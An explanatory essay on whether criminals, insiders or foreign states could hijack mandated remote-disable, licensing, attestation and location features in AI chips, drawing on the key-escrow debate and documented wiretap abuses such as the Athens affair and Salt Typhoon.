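# Could criminals or foreign states hijack government-mandated controls in AI chips?

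## What remote-control features in AI chips are and who could misuse them

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Data centres install them by the thousand, and the companies that train the largest models depend on them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones since 2022, mainly to keep them out of China, and some legislators and researchers now want features built into the chips to help enforce such rules. A chip might report its location, prove which software it is running, or stop working when its permission lapses. Each of these features gives someone other than the owner some remote control over the chip. A law requiring them would raise the question of who else could gain that control.

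Security engineers have raised a similar question about other technologies since the 1990s, when the US government wanted a guaranteed way into encrypted telephone calls. They argued that access built for one authority also ends up open to thieves, insiders and foreign states. *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, made the same argument in August 2025. The company denied building "kill switches and backdoors" into its chips and argued against ever adding them, because they would give hackers a way in. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may hesitate to buy a chip that Washington can switch off. That motive doesn't refute the argument. However, the phrase "kill switches and backdoors" covers features that differ a good deal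 in what a hacker could do with them.

### The chip, its firmware and its signing key

The chips at issue are high-end data-centre AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips made as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Few developers develop frontier AI, and each typically trains its models on very large numbers of advanced chips, sometimes more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

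An H100 sits on a board inside a server, often beside seven others and one or two ordinary processors that assign the work. Fast links join the chips within and between servers so that thousands of them can train one model. In most training runs the chips exchange results at every step and wait for one another, so losing a few can halt the run until the operator replaces them and restarts from the last saved copy. Messages from outside normally reach the chips only through the host server and the data centre's network, both of which the owner runs. The owner can therefore block or delay a message from an authority, and an outsider who breaks into the owner's network may be able to send the chips messages.

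Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and manages its power, clock speed, communications and other functions. The chip's maker supplies it and issues updates. If a chip ran any firmware placed in its storage, anyone who could write to that storage could control the chip, so makers build in a signature check. The maker keeps a secret number, called a signing key, and fixes a matching public number in the chip at the factory. Before releasing firmware, the maker computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and uses the signing key to turn the hash into a signature. At start-up, the chip recomputes the hash, uses the public number to check that the signature matches it, and loads the firmware only if it does.

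In RSA, one widely used scheme, the public part is a large number n, the product of two secret primes, together with an exponent e. The signing key is a matching exponent d. For a hash h, leaving aside some formatting, the maker computes the signature

s = hᵈ mod n,

that is, the remainder when hᵈ is divided by n. The chip computes sᵉ mod n and checks that the answer is h. Anyone who knows n and e can do this second calculation. Nobody knows a practical way to do the first without d, short of splitting n into its primes, which is infeasible if n is large enough.

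The check shows only that someone with the use of the key signed exactly this firmware, not who that was or whether they acted freely. A thief who copies the key can make valid signatures, and so can an intruder who never sees the key but gets the maker's signing system to process a file. Badly written firmware also passes if its signature is genuine, and an attacker can then exploit the mistake without the key. Designers can apply the same check to commands and licences, with the same weaknesses.

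### Three families of feature

A remote disable, or kill switch, lets someone other than the owner stop or slow a chip from a distance, normally by sending a signed command. Under licensing, the chip needs a signed permission that expires after a set time or amount of work, and it stops or slows unless a new one arrives. In the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe, cryptographic circuitry on the chip enforces this rule, so the issuer needs no live connection to the chip.

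Attestation is a signed statement in which a chip identifies itself and the software it is running. The chip signs with its own secret key, and a remote party verifies the statement using a certificate that the chip's maker issued for that key. A regulator could use attestation to confirm that a data centre runs approved monitoring software, and a customer could use it to confirm that a rented machine has not been tampered with before sending it confidential data.

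Location verification checks whether a chip is where its exporter says it is. In the method that has drawn the most interest, computers at known places, called landmark servers, send the chip a signal and time the reply. The chip can be no further away than a signal could travel and return in that time, and combining timings from several servers narrows down its location.

Smuggling is the immediate reason governments want such features. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took 100,000 export-controlled chips into China in 2024. The plausible range ran from tens of thousands to a million, so the estimate shows little more than that the trade is large. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging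 Technology (CSET), similarly treats the diversion of chips to China as beyond dispute but its volume as unknown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling occurs. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has no reliable way to follow a chip after its first sale abroad.

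The other reason is that governments may later want to limit how developers train powerful models, or agree on such limits with one another, and would then need a way to check that developers were complying. O'Gara and colleagues argue that chips are the natural place to check, because data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that come from a handful of companies. A chip that reliably reported how much computation a training run had used would let an outsider test compliance with a rule like the one in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If done well, the check would not require the developer to hand over the model.

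O'Gara and colleagues also suggest combining two of the families. If chips are leaking to China through a third country, the United States might keep selling to that country if it could locate the chips and deactivate any that turned up in the wrong place. The kill switch would then depend on a location reading, so a false reading could shut down an honest owner's chips.

### Hijacking and evasion

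A control can be evaded or hijacked, and public discussion often confuses the two. Evasion occurs when the chip's owner, whose conduct the control is meant to restrict, defeats it. Hijacking occurs when someone other than the authority the control was designed for operates it.

A smuggler with chips in a forbidden country might try to evade a location check by delaying every reply to the landmark servers. This is a clumsy method, because delay can only make a chip seem farther away, and according to AI Frontiers, the resulting range of possible locations may be so wide that it invites suspicion. A hijacker instead takes over a control that works as designed. For example, a criminal might steal the key that signs disable commands and shut down a cloud company's chips, even though the chips are in the right country and their owner has broken no rule.

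A defence against owners who evade the controls can make hijacking worse, and vice versa. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the secret key on which location verification would rely is part of Nvidia's chip itself, very small and difficult to remove. This helps a regulator worried about evasion, but the harder a control is to remove, the longer a hijacker can keep using it against the chip's owner. Giving owners an off switch would solve their problem but defeat the purpose of the control. Some measures, such as keeping secret keys safe from theft, help against both threats. Still, a design that is excellent against smugglers may be poor against hijackers, and evidence about one threat settles little about the other.

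Supporters of location verification sometimes answer worries about backdoors by pointing to the iPhone, which reports its location and which its user can disable remotely after a theft. The comparison is fair evidence that such functions can work on a very large number of devices, but it is weaker on hijacking. A phone's owner chooses to disable it, whereas a mandated control in a chip responds to commands from someone the owner did not choose, and the owner cannot opt out.

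### Acting, observing and vouching

The damage a hijacker could do depends on what the feature lets its operator do. With a kill switch or a licence, the operator can stop the chip, slow it or let it run. Misuse of this power causes harm at once, and the victim notices.

Location checks and usage reports let whoever controls them observe chips and their users. Misuse can go unnoticed for years, and the harm depends heavily on how much the feature reveals. Burga defends timing checks on the grounds that they disclose only a chip's rough location and nothing about what is happening inside it. That seems right for a single exchange of signals, but a register of the results would reveal much more. CSET recommends making one entity responsible for knowing and checking the intended location of every chip, even after the chip changes hands, because scattered responsibility makes non-compliance easier.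 A spy who copied that entity's files would learn where many countries keep their advanced computing capacity. O'Gara and colleagues discuss reports on the quantity of computation, the data and the training techniques behind a model, which could reveal even more if their privacy protections failed.

A less familiar danger is the misuse of attestation, which is used to vouch for a chip or machine to people who rely on it. Whoever controls the keys behind it could certify a chip that does not exist, or make a machine full of spyware pass as clean so that a customer hands over confidential data. They could also withdraw trust from a sound chip, which could leave its owner with expensive hardware that no customer or regulator will accept.

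A single feature can give more than one of these three powers. A licence issuer can observe as well as act, because it sees how many permissions each customer requests. If a rule requires a good attestation to renew a licence, the power to vouch is also a power to stop the chip. The key that signs firmware can give its holder all three. Petrie thinks Nvidia could add location checks to its existing chips with a firmware update alone, because the hardware for communication is already there. Someone else with the same key could add functions that no law required. Chip makers hold this key with or without a mandate, so a fair account of the risk has to identify what a mandate adds.

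### Who might misuse the controls

Extortionists would want the power to disable chips. Ransomware gangs make their money by encrypting a victim's files and demanding payment to restore them. With control of a kill switch or a licence server, they could idle a data centre that cost billions of dollars without touching a file, and the pressure on the victim to pay would grow with each hour of downtime. They would need the damage to be reversible, since a victim whose chips are permanently dead has nothing to pay for. Licensing would suit them because a new licence makes the chips work again.

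An insider is someone with legitimate access to the system, such as an engineer at the chip maker who can submit firmware for signing or an official who issues licences. Some would act on their own, for money or out of a grievance. Insiders matter at least as much because a gang or a spy agency can bribe or threaten one instead of breaking in. The more organisations are involved, the more insiders there are. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. There is a good case for that, but it also gives another workforce access to the system.

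Foreign intelligence services would mostly prefer to use their access to gather information and forge attestations. A service might want to know where a rival's chips are and which companies are assembling enough of them for a large training run. Forged attestations could be more useful, because they could lead a developer to load a valuable model onto a machine that the service secretly controls. Shutting chips down would be a poor use of this access in peacetime, because the owner would start looking for the cause.

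A state at war might use up in one day the access that its spies had protected for years. If the enemy's banks, hospitals or armed forces relied on AI running in data centres, the ability to stop thousands of chips at a chosen time would be a weapon. O'Gara and colleagues make the related point that once AI is part of critical infrastructure, a successful attack on the computing behind it could do significant harm. Unlike an extortionist, a state at war would not need to be able to undo the damage. It would need to reach many chips, and a control that works through one key on every chip of a given model reaches more of them than a flaw in one company's network.

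The authorised government could also misuse these controls, although calling this hijacking stretches the definition. For example, a law might allow an agency to disable smuggled chips, and the agency might disable lawfully purchased ones to gain leverage in a trade dispute. Its keys would be genuine and its commands would pass every check on the chip, but the law would not authorise its purpose. Foreign customers may consider this the most likely misuse. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could also help governments extend surveillance and suppress legitimate activity at home. Better protection against thieves would not prevent either case. The limits would have to come from the law and from rules about who must agree before a command is valid.

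### The position in December 2026

The United States is close to a mandate. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that on 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip-export bills that members of his committee want in the annual defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips, which already covers more than 100,000 of them. The tool also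 checks the integrity of chips cryptographically, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. As described, the bill's tracking requirement and Nvidia's tool are for monitoring and verifying chips, not switching them off.

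## The key-escrow argument, premise by premise

Nvidia's warning about kill switches is a short version of an argument that security engineers first developed about encryption. They were responding to the Clipper chip, a component for scrambling telephone calls that President Clinton announced in April 1993, according to a 2018 *Wired* article by Steven Levy, reproduced by Columbia Engineering. The government would keep a copy of each chip's decryption key and use it when it had a warrant, an arrangement called key escrow. Few people bought Clipper devices, and by 2000 the government had stopped pressing for escrow.

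Eleven cryptographers and engineers, including Ronald Rivest, an inventor of RSA, and Whitfield Diffie, a founder of public-key cryptography, wrote the main technical case against key escrow. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), they examined what it would take to give governments the access they wanted. They reissued the report a year later with a new preface, and observed that nobody had published a substantive reply (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998). When the director of the FBI and the British prime minister revived the demand, the same eleven and four others argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that the danger had grown. They called what governments wanted "exceptional access", meaning a way into a system for an authority that is not a party to its normal use.

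In the 1990s, Abelson and colleagues argued that the risks of key escrow came from the government's requirements and would appear in any design that met them. The government wanted access to nearly all encryption, including live communications and stored files, without the user's knowledge, at any hour and at short notice. A control on AI chips might not share all these requirements, and any part of the argument that depends on a missing requirement would not apply to it.

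### Keys that must always be within reach

An organisation that seldom needs a valuable key can keep it offline, locked in a safe. Abelson and colleagues suggested that a firm with encrypted archives might do best to put its spare keys in a bank deposit box. US export regulations of the time ruled this out for escrowed keys, because they required whoever held them to answer a government request within two hours, day or night. In that time the holder would have to verify that the requester belonged to one of more than 17,000 American law-enforcement bodies, and that the court order was genuine and covered the user, data and period in question. It would also have to retrieve the key, send it securely and log what it had done, which would leave little time to investigate anything suspicious.

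The other usual precaution is to split the key into shares and give each to a different organisation. In one scheme that the National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) describes, decrypting a message takes any three of five shares, so a thief has to steal from three organisations instead of one. A two-hour deadline removes much of this protection. Each organisation needs either staff on duty all night or a server that releases its share automatically, and if the servers apply the same check, one convincing forgery may get past them all. Abelson and colleagues also pointed out that the system that assembles the shares, and the complete key, are new places to attack. In the 1990s they treated splitting as an expensive partial remedy. By 2015 they thought that the demand for speed made both offline storage and splitting impractical.

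Some computer scientists disagreed. At a 2016 workshop, Butler Lampson of Microsoft, a Turing Award winner, proposed dividing keys among several trusted escrow agents. According to the National Academies, he argued that the added risk would be small compared with the ordinary risks of computing, though he accepted that his scheme relied on bug-free computers and trustworthy people at each agent. Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, questioned the deadline. He proposed storing the unlocking key inside the phone, behind a lock that nobody could open without holding the phone and waiting out a delay.

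Abelson and colleagues had already considered a slower system, and doubted that many secure systems could work on such a scale even with a day to respond. That seems right for police work, because there are so many requests. The National Academies thought tens of thousands a year was a reasonable guess for phones in the United States, and a manufacturer that received 10,000 of them would have to handle about 40 every working day. This argument is about volume, though, while the original was about speed. Frequent requests or short deadlines would each be enough to prevent the holders from keeping a key locked in a safe. Neither problem arises if they need the key twice a year and know a week ahead.

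### A target that grows with the number of locks

With key escrow, a thief who wants the secrets of a thousand companies may need only one break-in instead of a thousand. Suppose a key opens N devices and access to each is worth v to the thief. An attack that succeeds with probability p is then worth attempting if it costs less than p × N × v. This threshold grows in proportion to N, but the cost of a bribe or a break-in may not.

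The damage from a theft depends on the design. In the simplest design, every user's software encrypts its keys with the escrow agent's single public key, so anyone who steals the matching private key can decrypt them all. Abelson and colleagues considered this among the worst designs for robustness and noted that several commercial products worked almost exactly this way. An agent can limit the damage by using a separate key for each customer, but then it has many more keys to distribute and look after.

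The thief may also be an insider. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues pointed to the recent theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Many federal agencies had relied on that office, so its weakness exposed them too, and the stolen records would give outsiders leverage over government employees for years.

One reply to this argument comes from intelligence agencies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has long worked with a doctrine called "nobody but us", under which it can tolerate a weakness that only it can exploit. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, illustrated the idea in 2013 with a flaw that would take a vast number of supercomputers to use. Such an advantage shrinks over time. In the 1990s the United States allowed companies to export encryption with keys of only 40 bits, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. A machine that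 tries a billion keys a second can try them all in 18 minutes, whereas it would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key. The National Academies concluded that many parties could now exploit such short keys. The weak settings also remained in some systems after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that an attacker could force some web connections to use them.

The doctrine is more plausible when the advantage is a secret key. Rivals can't find the key by studying the device, and if the key is long enough, buying more hardware won't let them compute it for a long time. Clipper's designers relied on this kind of advantage. But anyone who obtains a copy of the key has the same advantage, so the dispute is again about whether an organisation can keep a heavily used secret for decades.

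### Ozzie's comparison with update keys

Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, thought that phone makers already do what key escrow would require. Every maker guards a signing key for its software updates, and the theft of that key could endanger its customers on a similar scale to the theft of an escrow key. Ozzie asked why the public, if it trusts Apple with a signing key, should not trust it with an escrow key too.

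Under his 2018 proposal, Clear, the phone's maker generates a pair of keys, puts the public one in every phone and locks the private one in a vault. Each new phone creates a secret PIN that can unlock it, encrypts the PIN with the public key and stores the result. Police with a warrant read the encrypted PIN off a seized phone and send it to the maker, whose staff decrypt it in the vault and send back the PIN. When the phone unlocks, a chip inside it permanently freezes the contents, so nobody can tamper with the evidence or keep using the phone. Lampson told Levy, in the article that Columbia Engineering reproduces, that the approach was "completely reasonable".

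Critics replied that makers would use the two keys very differently. In *Keys Under Doormats*, a slide talk that shares the 2015 report's title, Bellovin estimated that a maker uses its signing keys tens of times a year and would use an unlocking key tens of times a day or more. He added in *An Evaluation of the Ozzie Proposal* that makers schedule signing in advance and can take extra precautions, while people who do the same check all day stop paying attention.

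An unlocking key is also easier to exploit than an update key. The National Academies explain that someone who steals an update key must still write malicious software that works on the target, which takes skill, whereas someone with an unlocking key needs only the phone. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal*, judged unlocking keys far more valuable for most attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie's "Clear" Proposal* (2018) that a maker can revoke a signing key after discovering that someone unauthorized has it, but might never learn that a skilled thief had copied an unlocking key.

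Ozzie answered that large companies already handle keys in bulk, as Apple does when it verifies thousands of app developers. This answer has some merit. The security blog Errata Security (2018) gave an even better example, Let's Encrypt, which keeps a signing key in a vault and has used it to certify hundreds of thousands of websites. But the same post called Let's Encrypt easy to subvert because it relies on the internet's name directory to check applicants. An attacker who can fool that check can get a certificate without entering the vault.

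The cryptographer Eran Tromer found that Clear had a weakness of this kind. The attack works even if the police and the phone's maker follow the rules and the private key never leaves the vault. As Bellovin describes it, a criminal gets hold of the victim's phone, makes it display its encrypted PIN and copies the code. The criminal then alters a second phone of the same model to display that code and gets the police to seize it, for instance by leaving it at a crime scene. The police get a warrant and send the code to the maker, which decrypts it and sends back the PIN. When the police show the PIN to the altered phone, the phone transmits it to the criminal.

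Ozzie accepted that the flaw was real and said he could fix it, and perhaps he could. But it should worry a designer that security experts had studied the scheme some months earlier and missed the flaw, which Tromer spotted during a talk.

### Complexity and the flaws it hides

Cryptographic systems are hard to get right even when nobody asks for an extra way in. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a short protocol for two computers to prove their identities to each other, and Gavin Lowe found a flaw in it 17 years later. Abelson and colleagues use this example to show how long proper scrutiny takes. They also cite Heartbleed, a missing check in widely used web encryption software, which went unnoticed for two years and exposed 17% of websites to data theft.

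Exceptional access would add key stores, request systems, identity checks and audit logs, run by different organisations. Any two of these parts can interact badly, and doubling the number of parts from ten to twenty more than quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190. Abelson and colleagues write that by 1998, most escrow proposals, including the NSA's, had shown weaknesses after their first implementation.

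Clipper, the usual example, shows that very capable designers make mistakes with escrow, but not that those mistakes help thieves. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at Bell Labs, found a way to evade Clipper, a flaw that Levy describes as fatal. The National Academies are more precise, reporting that researchers discovered several weaknesses that could have interfered with the government's access, but none that would have exposed users' conversations to anyone else.

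Escrow also works in some settings. Microsoft and Apple both sell disk encryption that can store a spare key, and many companies depend on such features when an employee forgets a password. Abelson and colleagues wrote that small key-recovery systems were not difficult to build, but they had doubts about a system covering thousands of products, thousands of agencies and millions of users around the world. AI chips come from a handful of companies, so a system for controlling them could be much smaller, depending on how many governments and contractors helped run it.

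Safeguards add complexity too. Clear needed a tamper-resistant processor in each phone to freeze the phone after it was unlocked. Apple had been fitting a similar processor since 2013, mainly to stop people guessing passcodes, and Green noted on Cryptography Engineering that by 2018 two companies were selling ways around it. One of them, Grayshift, charged $15,000 for a tool that opened 300 phones, according to Bellovin and colleagues. Apple had more money and more control over its hardware than almost any other manufacturer, so a proposal that assumes an unbreakable chip needs strong evidence that one can be built.

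### Covert use

A wiretap is useless if the suspect knows about it, so governments wanted to recover keys without telling their owners. Even companies that held their own keys would have had to isolate the staff who answered government requests. Abelson and colleagues argued that this secrecy removed the first line of defence, the owner's vigilance. When a firm recovers a file openly, the employee concerned can object and an auditor can ask who approved it. If the recovery is secret, the victim cannot tell a fraudulent one from a lawful one, because both are hidden.

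In 2015 Abelson and colleagues added that secret use makes security testing harder and less effective. They don't explain why, but part of the reason is probably that users find many bugs by running into them and complaining, which they can't do with a function they can't see. In *Risky Business* (2018), Shostack raised a different obstacle to testing Clear. Clear's hardware would be so tightly locked that only Apple, well-resourced states and sellers of phone-cracking tools could examine the code. This problem would remain even if every use of the system were public.

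A designer can make misuse easy to notice, as Ozzie did by having the phone freeze. Green thought this was better than nothing, and practically the only way anyone would ever discover that a master key had been stolen. But the freeze comes too late for the person whose files the thief has read, and it doesn't help find bugs in advance. For AI chips, covert misuse is a bigger concern with features that observe than with those that stop a chip.

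### The same access for other governments

Abelson and colleagues suspected that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If people in China use a messaging app from a British developer, must the developer give the Chinese police access? Would German and French companies buy systems that the US government could open? In *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (2018), Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues thought it "all but certain" that most other developed countries would insist on similar access if the United States legislated for it. Many would also want an unlocking centre on their own soil. Each centre adds staff, keys to protect and requests from officials whom the manufacturer has no good way to identify.

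A fair objection is that foreign governments can make these demands whatever Washington does, as the National Academies acknowledge, so American restraint would achieve little. The best answer is that a company finds it easier to refuse to build a capability than to refuse to use one it already has, especially when a large market is at stake. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about politics and bargaining, on which cryptographers have no special authority. The National Academies also suggest that some foreign customers might accept escrow if the keys stayed in their own country, although this would give keys to repressive governments.

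### A presumption, not a proof

When critics of key escrow discuss a particular design, they usually argue that it is unlikely to be safe, not that a safe design is impossible. Bellovin and colleagues allow that a safe version of Clear is possible, "though to us, not plausible". Green, on Cryptography Engineering, expects such systems to fail "with high probability". Bellovin concedes that designers might get the protocol right but says they wouldn't know they had. Some of the critics' language does suggest impossibility, as when the 2015 report calls the proposals "unworkable in practice". Ozzie told Levy that he was trying to "refute the argument that it can't be done", and a single workable design would do that.

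A small part of the argument does hold as a matter of logic. Let A be the event that an attacker gets in by an existing route, and B the event that the attacker gets in by the new one. Then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term can't be negative, so adding a route never lowers the risk if everything else stays the same. The National Academies accept this, writing that exceptional access "necessarily weakens" security to some degree. But the equation doesn't give the size of the last term, which could be one in three or one in a billion, and everything else may not stay the same. The National Academies point out that a mainstream product with exceptional access could be safer than a rival without it, if the rival comes from a small team with few resources.

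The size of the added risk is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence on it is indirect. In 1996 the National Research Council recommended testing an escrow scheme at full scale before making one compulsory. According to the National Academies, nobody has run such a test for communications. The critics reason from the general record of complex software and from a few cases of outsiders taking over wiretapping functions in telephone networks. This evidence is enough to justify a presumption against new access, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often such access would fail.

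Two later groups tried to shift the debate to specific designs. The National Academies proposed eight questions to ask of any plan, covering its effectiveness, security, effects on civil liberties, commercial effects, cost, legality, international consequences and oversight. In 2019 a working group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to drop absolute positions and examine particular proposals, beginning with locked phones. Bellovin and colleagues applied the Academies' questions to Clear, found that it lacked the detail needed to answer most of them, and concluded that it would be foolish to base a law on it.

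Their conclusion puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the access. This is reasonable for hardware because, as Abelson and colleagues observe, fixing security faults in devices already in use is expensive and often infeasible. If a legislature mandates a bad design, its flaws may remain for as long as the hardware lasts.

*Keys Under Doormats* compares exceptional access to a rule that all aircraft must be controllable from the ground. It says such a rule would help against a hijacker but would be so complex and risky that nobody takes the idea seriously. A kill switch for AI chips is more like ground control of aircraft than like a wiretap. But the comparison is only a few lines long and has no analysis behind it, so it adds little evidence about chips.

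### What belongs to encryption alone

Some of the strongest points in the two reports concern past messages. Modern messaging systems create a fresh key for each conversation and delete it afterwards. This practice, called forward secrecy, means that someone who later steals a server's long-term key still can't read earlier conversations. Escrow destroys that protection, because the authority can read an old message only if a key that opens it still exists. Abelson and colleagues note that letting police look back over a year of messages puts that whole year of messages at risk. Replacing a stolen escrow key protects future conversations, but not those the thief has already recorded.

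Escrow also conflicts with authenticated encryption, which uses a single temporary key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An authority that obtains the key in order to read messages could also use it to forge them.

Stealing the key that signs commands to stop a chip doesn't expose any past records. The thief can do harm until the chips stop accepting the key. That harm may be severe and replacing the key may be slow, but replacement ends it. Someone who copies a register of chip locations, however, also gets its history, and changing the key can't undo that.

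In another respect, the older argument understates the danger for chips. Abelson and colleagues contrasted escrow agents with certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for who owns which public key. They considered the theft of an authority's signing key much less serious because its only direct effect is to let the thief forge certificates. With a chip control, the main danger is forged commands or attestations. The critics thought update keys less tempting to steal than unlocking keys because a thief would still have to write working malware, but a thief with a disable key would need only a short command and a way to deliver it.

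### Premises to test against chip features

Five premises survive without the points about past messages. Each may hold fully, partly or not at all for a given chip feature.

1. Someone must keep a powerful key within reach, because the feature has to work at short notice or its operators use the key often.
2. One key, one set of records or one approval procedure covers many chips, so a single theft, bribe or forged request pays well.
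3. The feature adds code, hardware and organisations, and flaws in them could let outsiders in.
4. Someone can use the feature without the owner noticing, or independent experts can't test it properly.
5. Other governments will demand the same power, which adds keyholders and requests.

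## Documented cases of built-in access used by the wrong party

Most of the evidence on these premises comes from telephone networks, because governments got from phone companies much of the access they failed to get from makers of encryption. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to design their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Other countries have similar laws, so equipment makers build a tapping function into the switches that connect calls and sell those switches around the world. Wiretaps only let their operator observe. There is much less evidence about functions that stop a device, and it comes from cars, phones and laptops.

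### Taps in the telephone network

On 24 January 2005, a switch at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, began reporting that text messages from another operator had not arrived. Vodafone asked Ericsson, the Swedish maker of the switch, to investigate. Ericsson found hidden software that was copying the calls of about 100 customers to other mobile phones. The customers included the prime minister and his wife, and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis used parliamentary testimony and technical documents to work out how the software operated.

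Ericsson split lawful tapping between two programs. One, inside the switch, copies a call and sends the copy to a police line. The other is a management program where the phone company's staff enter each warrant. Each program keeps its own list, so an auditor can compare them, and a tap with no matching warrant is a sign of misuse. Vodafone had received the tapping program in an upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management program. The intruders altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the switch so that their own software could start taps directly. They hid this software from the commands that administrators use to list running programs, and they could switch off the activity log by typing six spaces after an ordinary command. The intrusion was exposed when an update to the intruders' software blocked text messages.

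Abelson and colleagues wrote that the operation lasted ten months and that its victims were 100 senior members of the Greek government. In Prevelakis and Spinellis's chronology, it lasted about seven months, from early August 2004 to 8 March 2005, and their list of victims also includes activists, journalists and a US embassy employee. Nobody knows who did it. Vodafone removed the software at once, which probably warned the culprits, and later lost access logs and destroyed visitor books. Some observers suspected staff at Vodafone or at an Athens contractor that wrote software for Ericsson's switches, and others suspected an American spy agency.

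The case supports the premise that added code gives outsiders new opportunities. It also supports the premise about covert use, because the tapping function was designed to be hidden from the person tapped and this hid it from the phone company too. But the intruders did not get in through the tapping function. Anyone who can rewrite a switch's software while it runs already controls the switch, so the built-in function mainly saved them from writing their own.

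Vodafone had never activated the interception function. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that operators had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to do so, but the intruders activated it without paying. Greece's decree on interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone removed the rogue software, so the function was in the country before the rules for using it were in force. A chip maker that puts a control in every chip and activates it only where the law requires could create the same situation.

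Ericsson's switches may have been no worse than others. Abelson and colleagues report that when the NSA examined switches built to comply with wiretapping mandates, it found security problems in every one submitted. Their source is a private communication in 2011 from Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, to Susan Landau, who co-wrote the report. Abelson and colleagues don't say how many switches were examined or how serious the problems were, and they make no comparison with switches that lack a tapping function. Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, showed publicly in 2010 that Cisco's design for tapping internet traffic was insecure. Cisco had published the design several years before, and several European carriers had installed insecure versions. Both findings concern exploitable flaws, and neither includes a known victim.

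Telecom Italia is the usual example of misuse by insiders. According to Abelson and colleagues, people inside the company appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including politicians, judges and journalists, for money, possibly through blackmail. The figure comes from a 2007 Italian newspaper report. The company's former chairman, Marco Tronchetti Provera, denied any involvement by the company. Fierce Network reported him as saying that 344 pages of official documents contained "not one line" about wiretaps by Telecom Italia.

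His denial was self-interested, but what prosecutors eventually proved does look different from mass wiretapping. A Milan court convicted seven people of helping compile illegal dossiers and awarded the victims 12 million euros, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano. The company's former security chief, Giuliano Tavaroli, had already accepted a sentence of four years and two months in a plea bargain. EDRi's *Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal* (2006) describes an internal system called Radar that could record sensitive information about millions of Italians. The case is good evidence that trusted staff will exploit information their employer holds, but weaker evidence that they took over functions built for the police. The insider risk would still apply to a register of chip locations, because its staff would also have access to sensitive information.

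### Lists of surveillance targets

A spy may learn more from the list of people under surveillance than from the surveillance itself. Chinese hackers who broke into Google several years before 2013 reached a database with years of information about US surveillance targets, including court orders, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by The Japan Times (2013). Former officials thought the hackers wanted to find out which Chinese agents the Americans had identified. Nobody has published how many people the database covered, how long the hackers had access or how much they learned.

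Microsoft executive Dave Aucsmith, quoted in Datamation, said attackers had also looked for the accounts on which his company had wiretap orders, and called this "brilliant counter-intelligence". At the time of the Google breach, the security writer Bruce Schneier made a stronger claim, repeated in Dark Reading's *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation*, that the hackers got into activists' email through the system Google had built to answer search warrants. The officials quoted in 2013 described access to a database, a narrower claim that is safer to rely on. Their account still supports the premise that concentrated records attract thieves. Google had to keep such records to answer court orders, and having them all in one place made them valuable to a foreign government.

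The largest known case began to emerge in 2024, when US officials disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon had spent years inside telephone networks. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that the hackers had obtained customers' call records, information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement, and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. Officials also said the hackers had entered some of the portals that agencies use to submit court orders, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Intelligence agencies use the same portals for some foreign surveillance, so the breach could show China which of its operations the Americans were watching.

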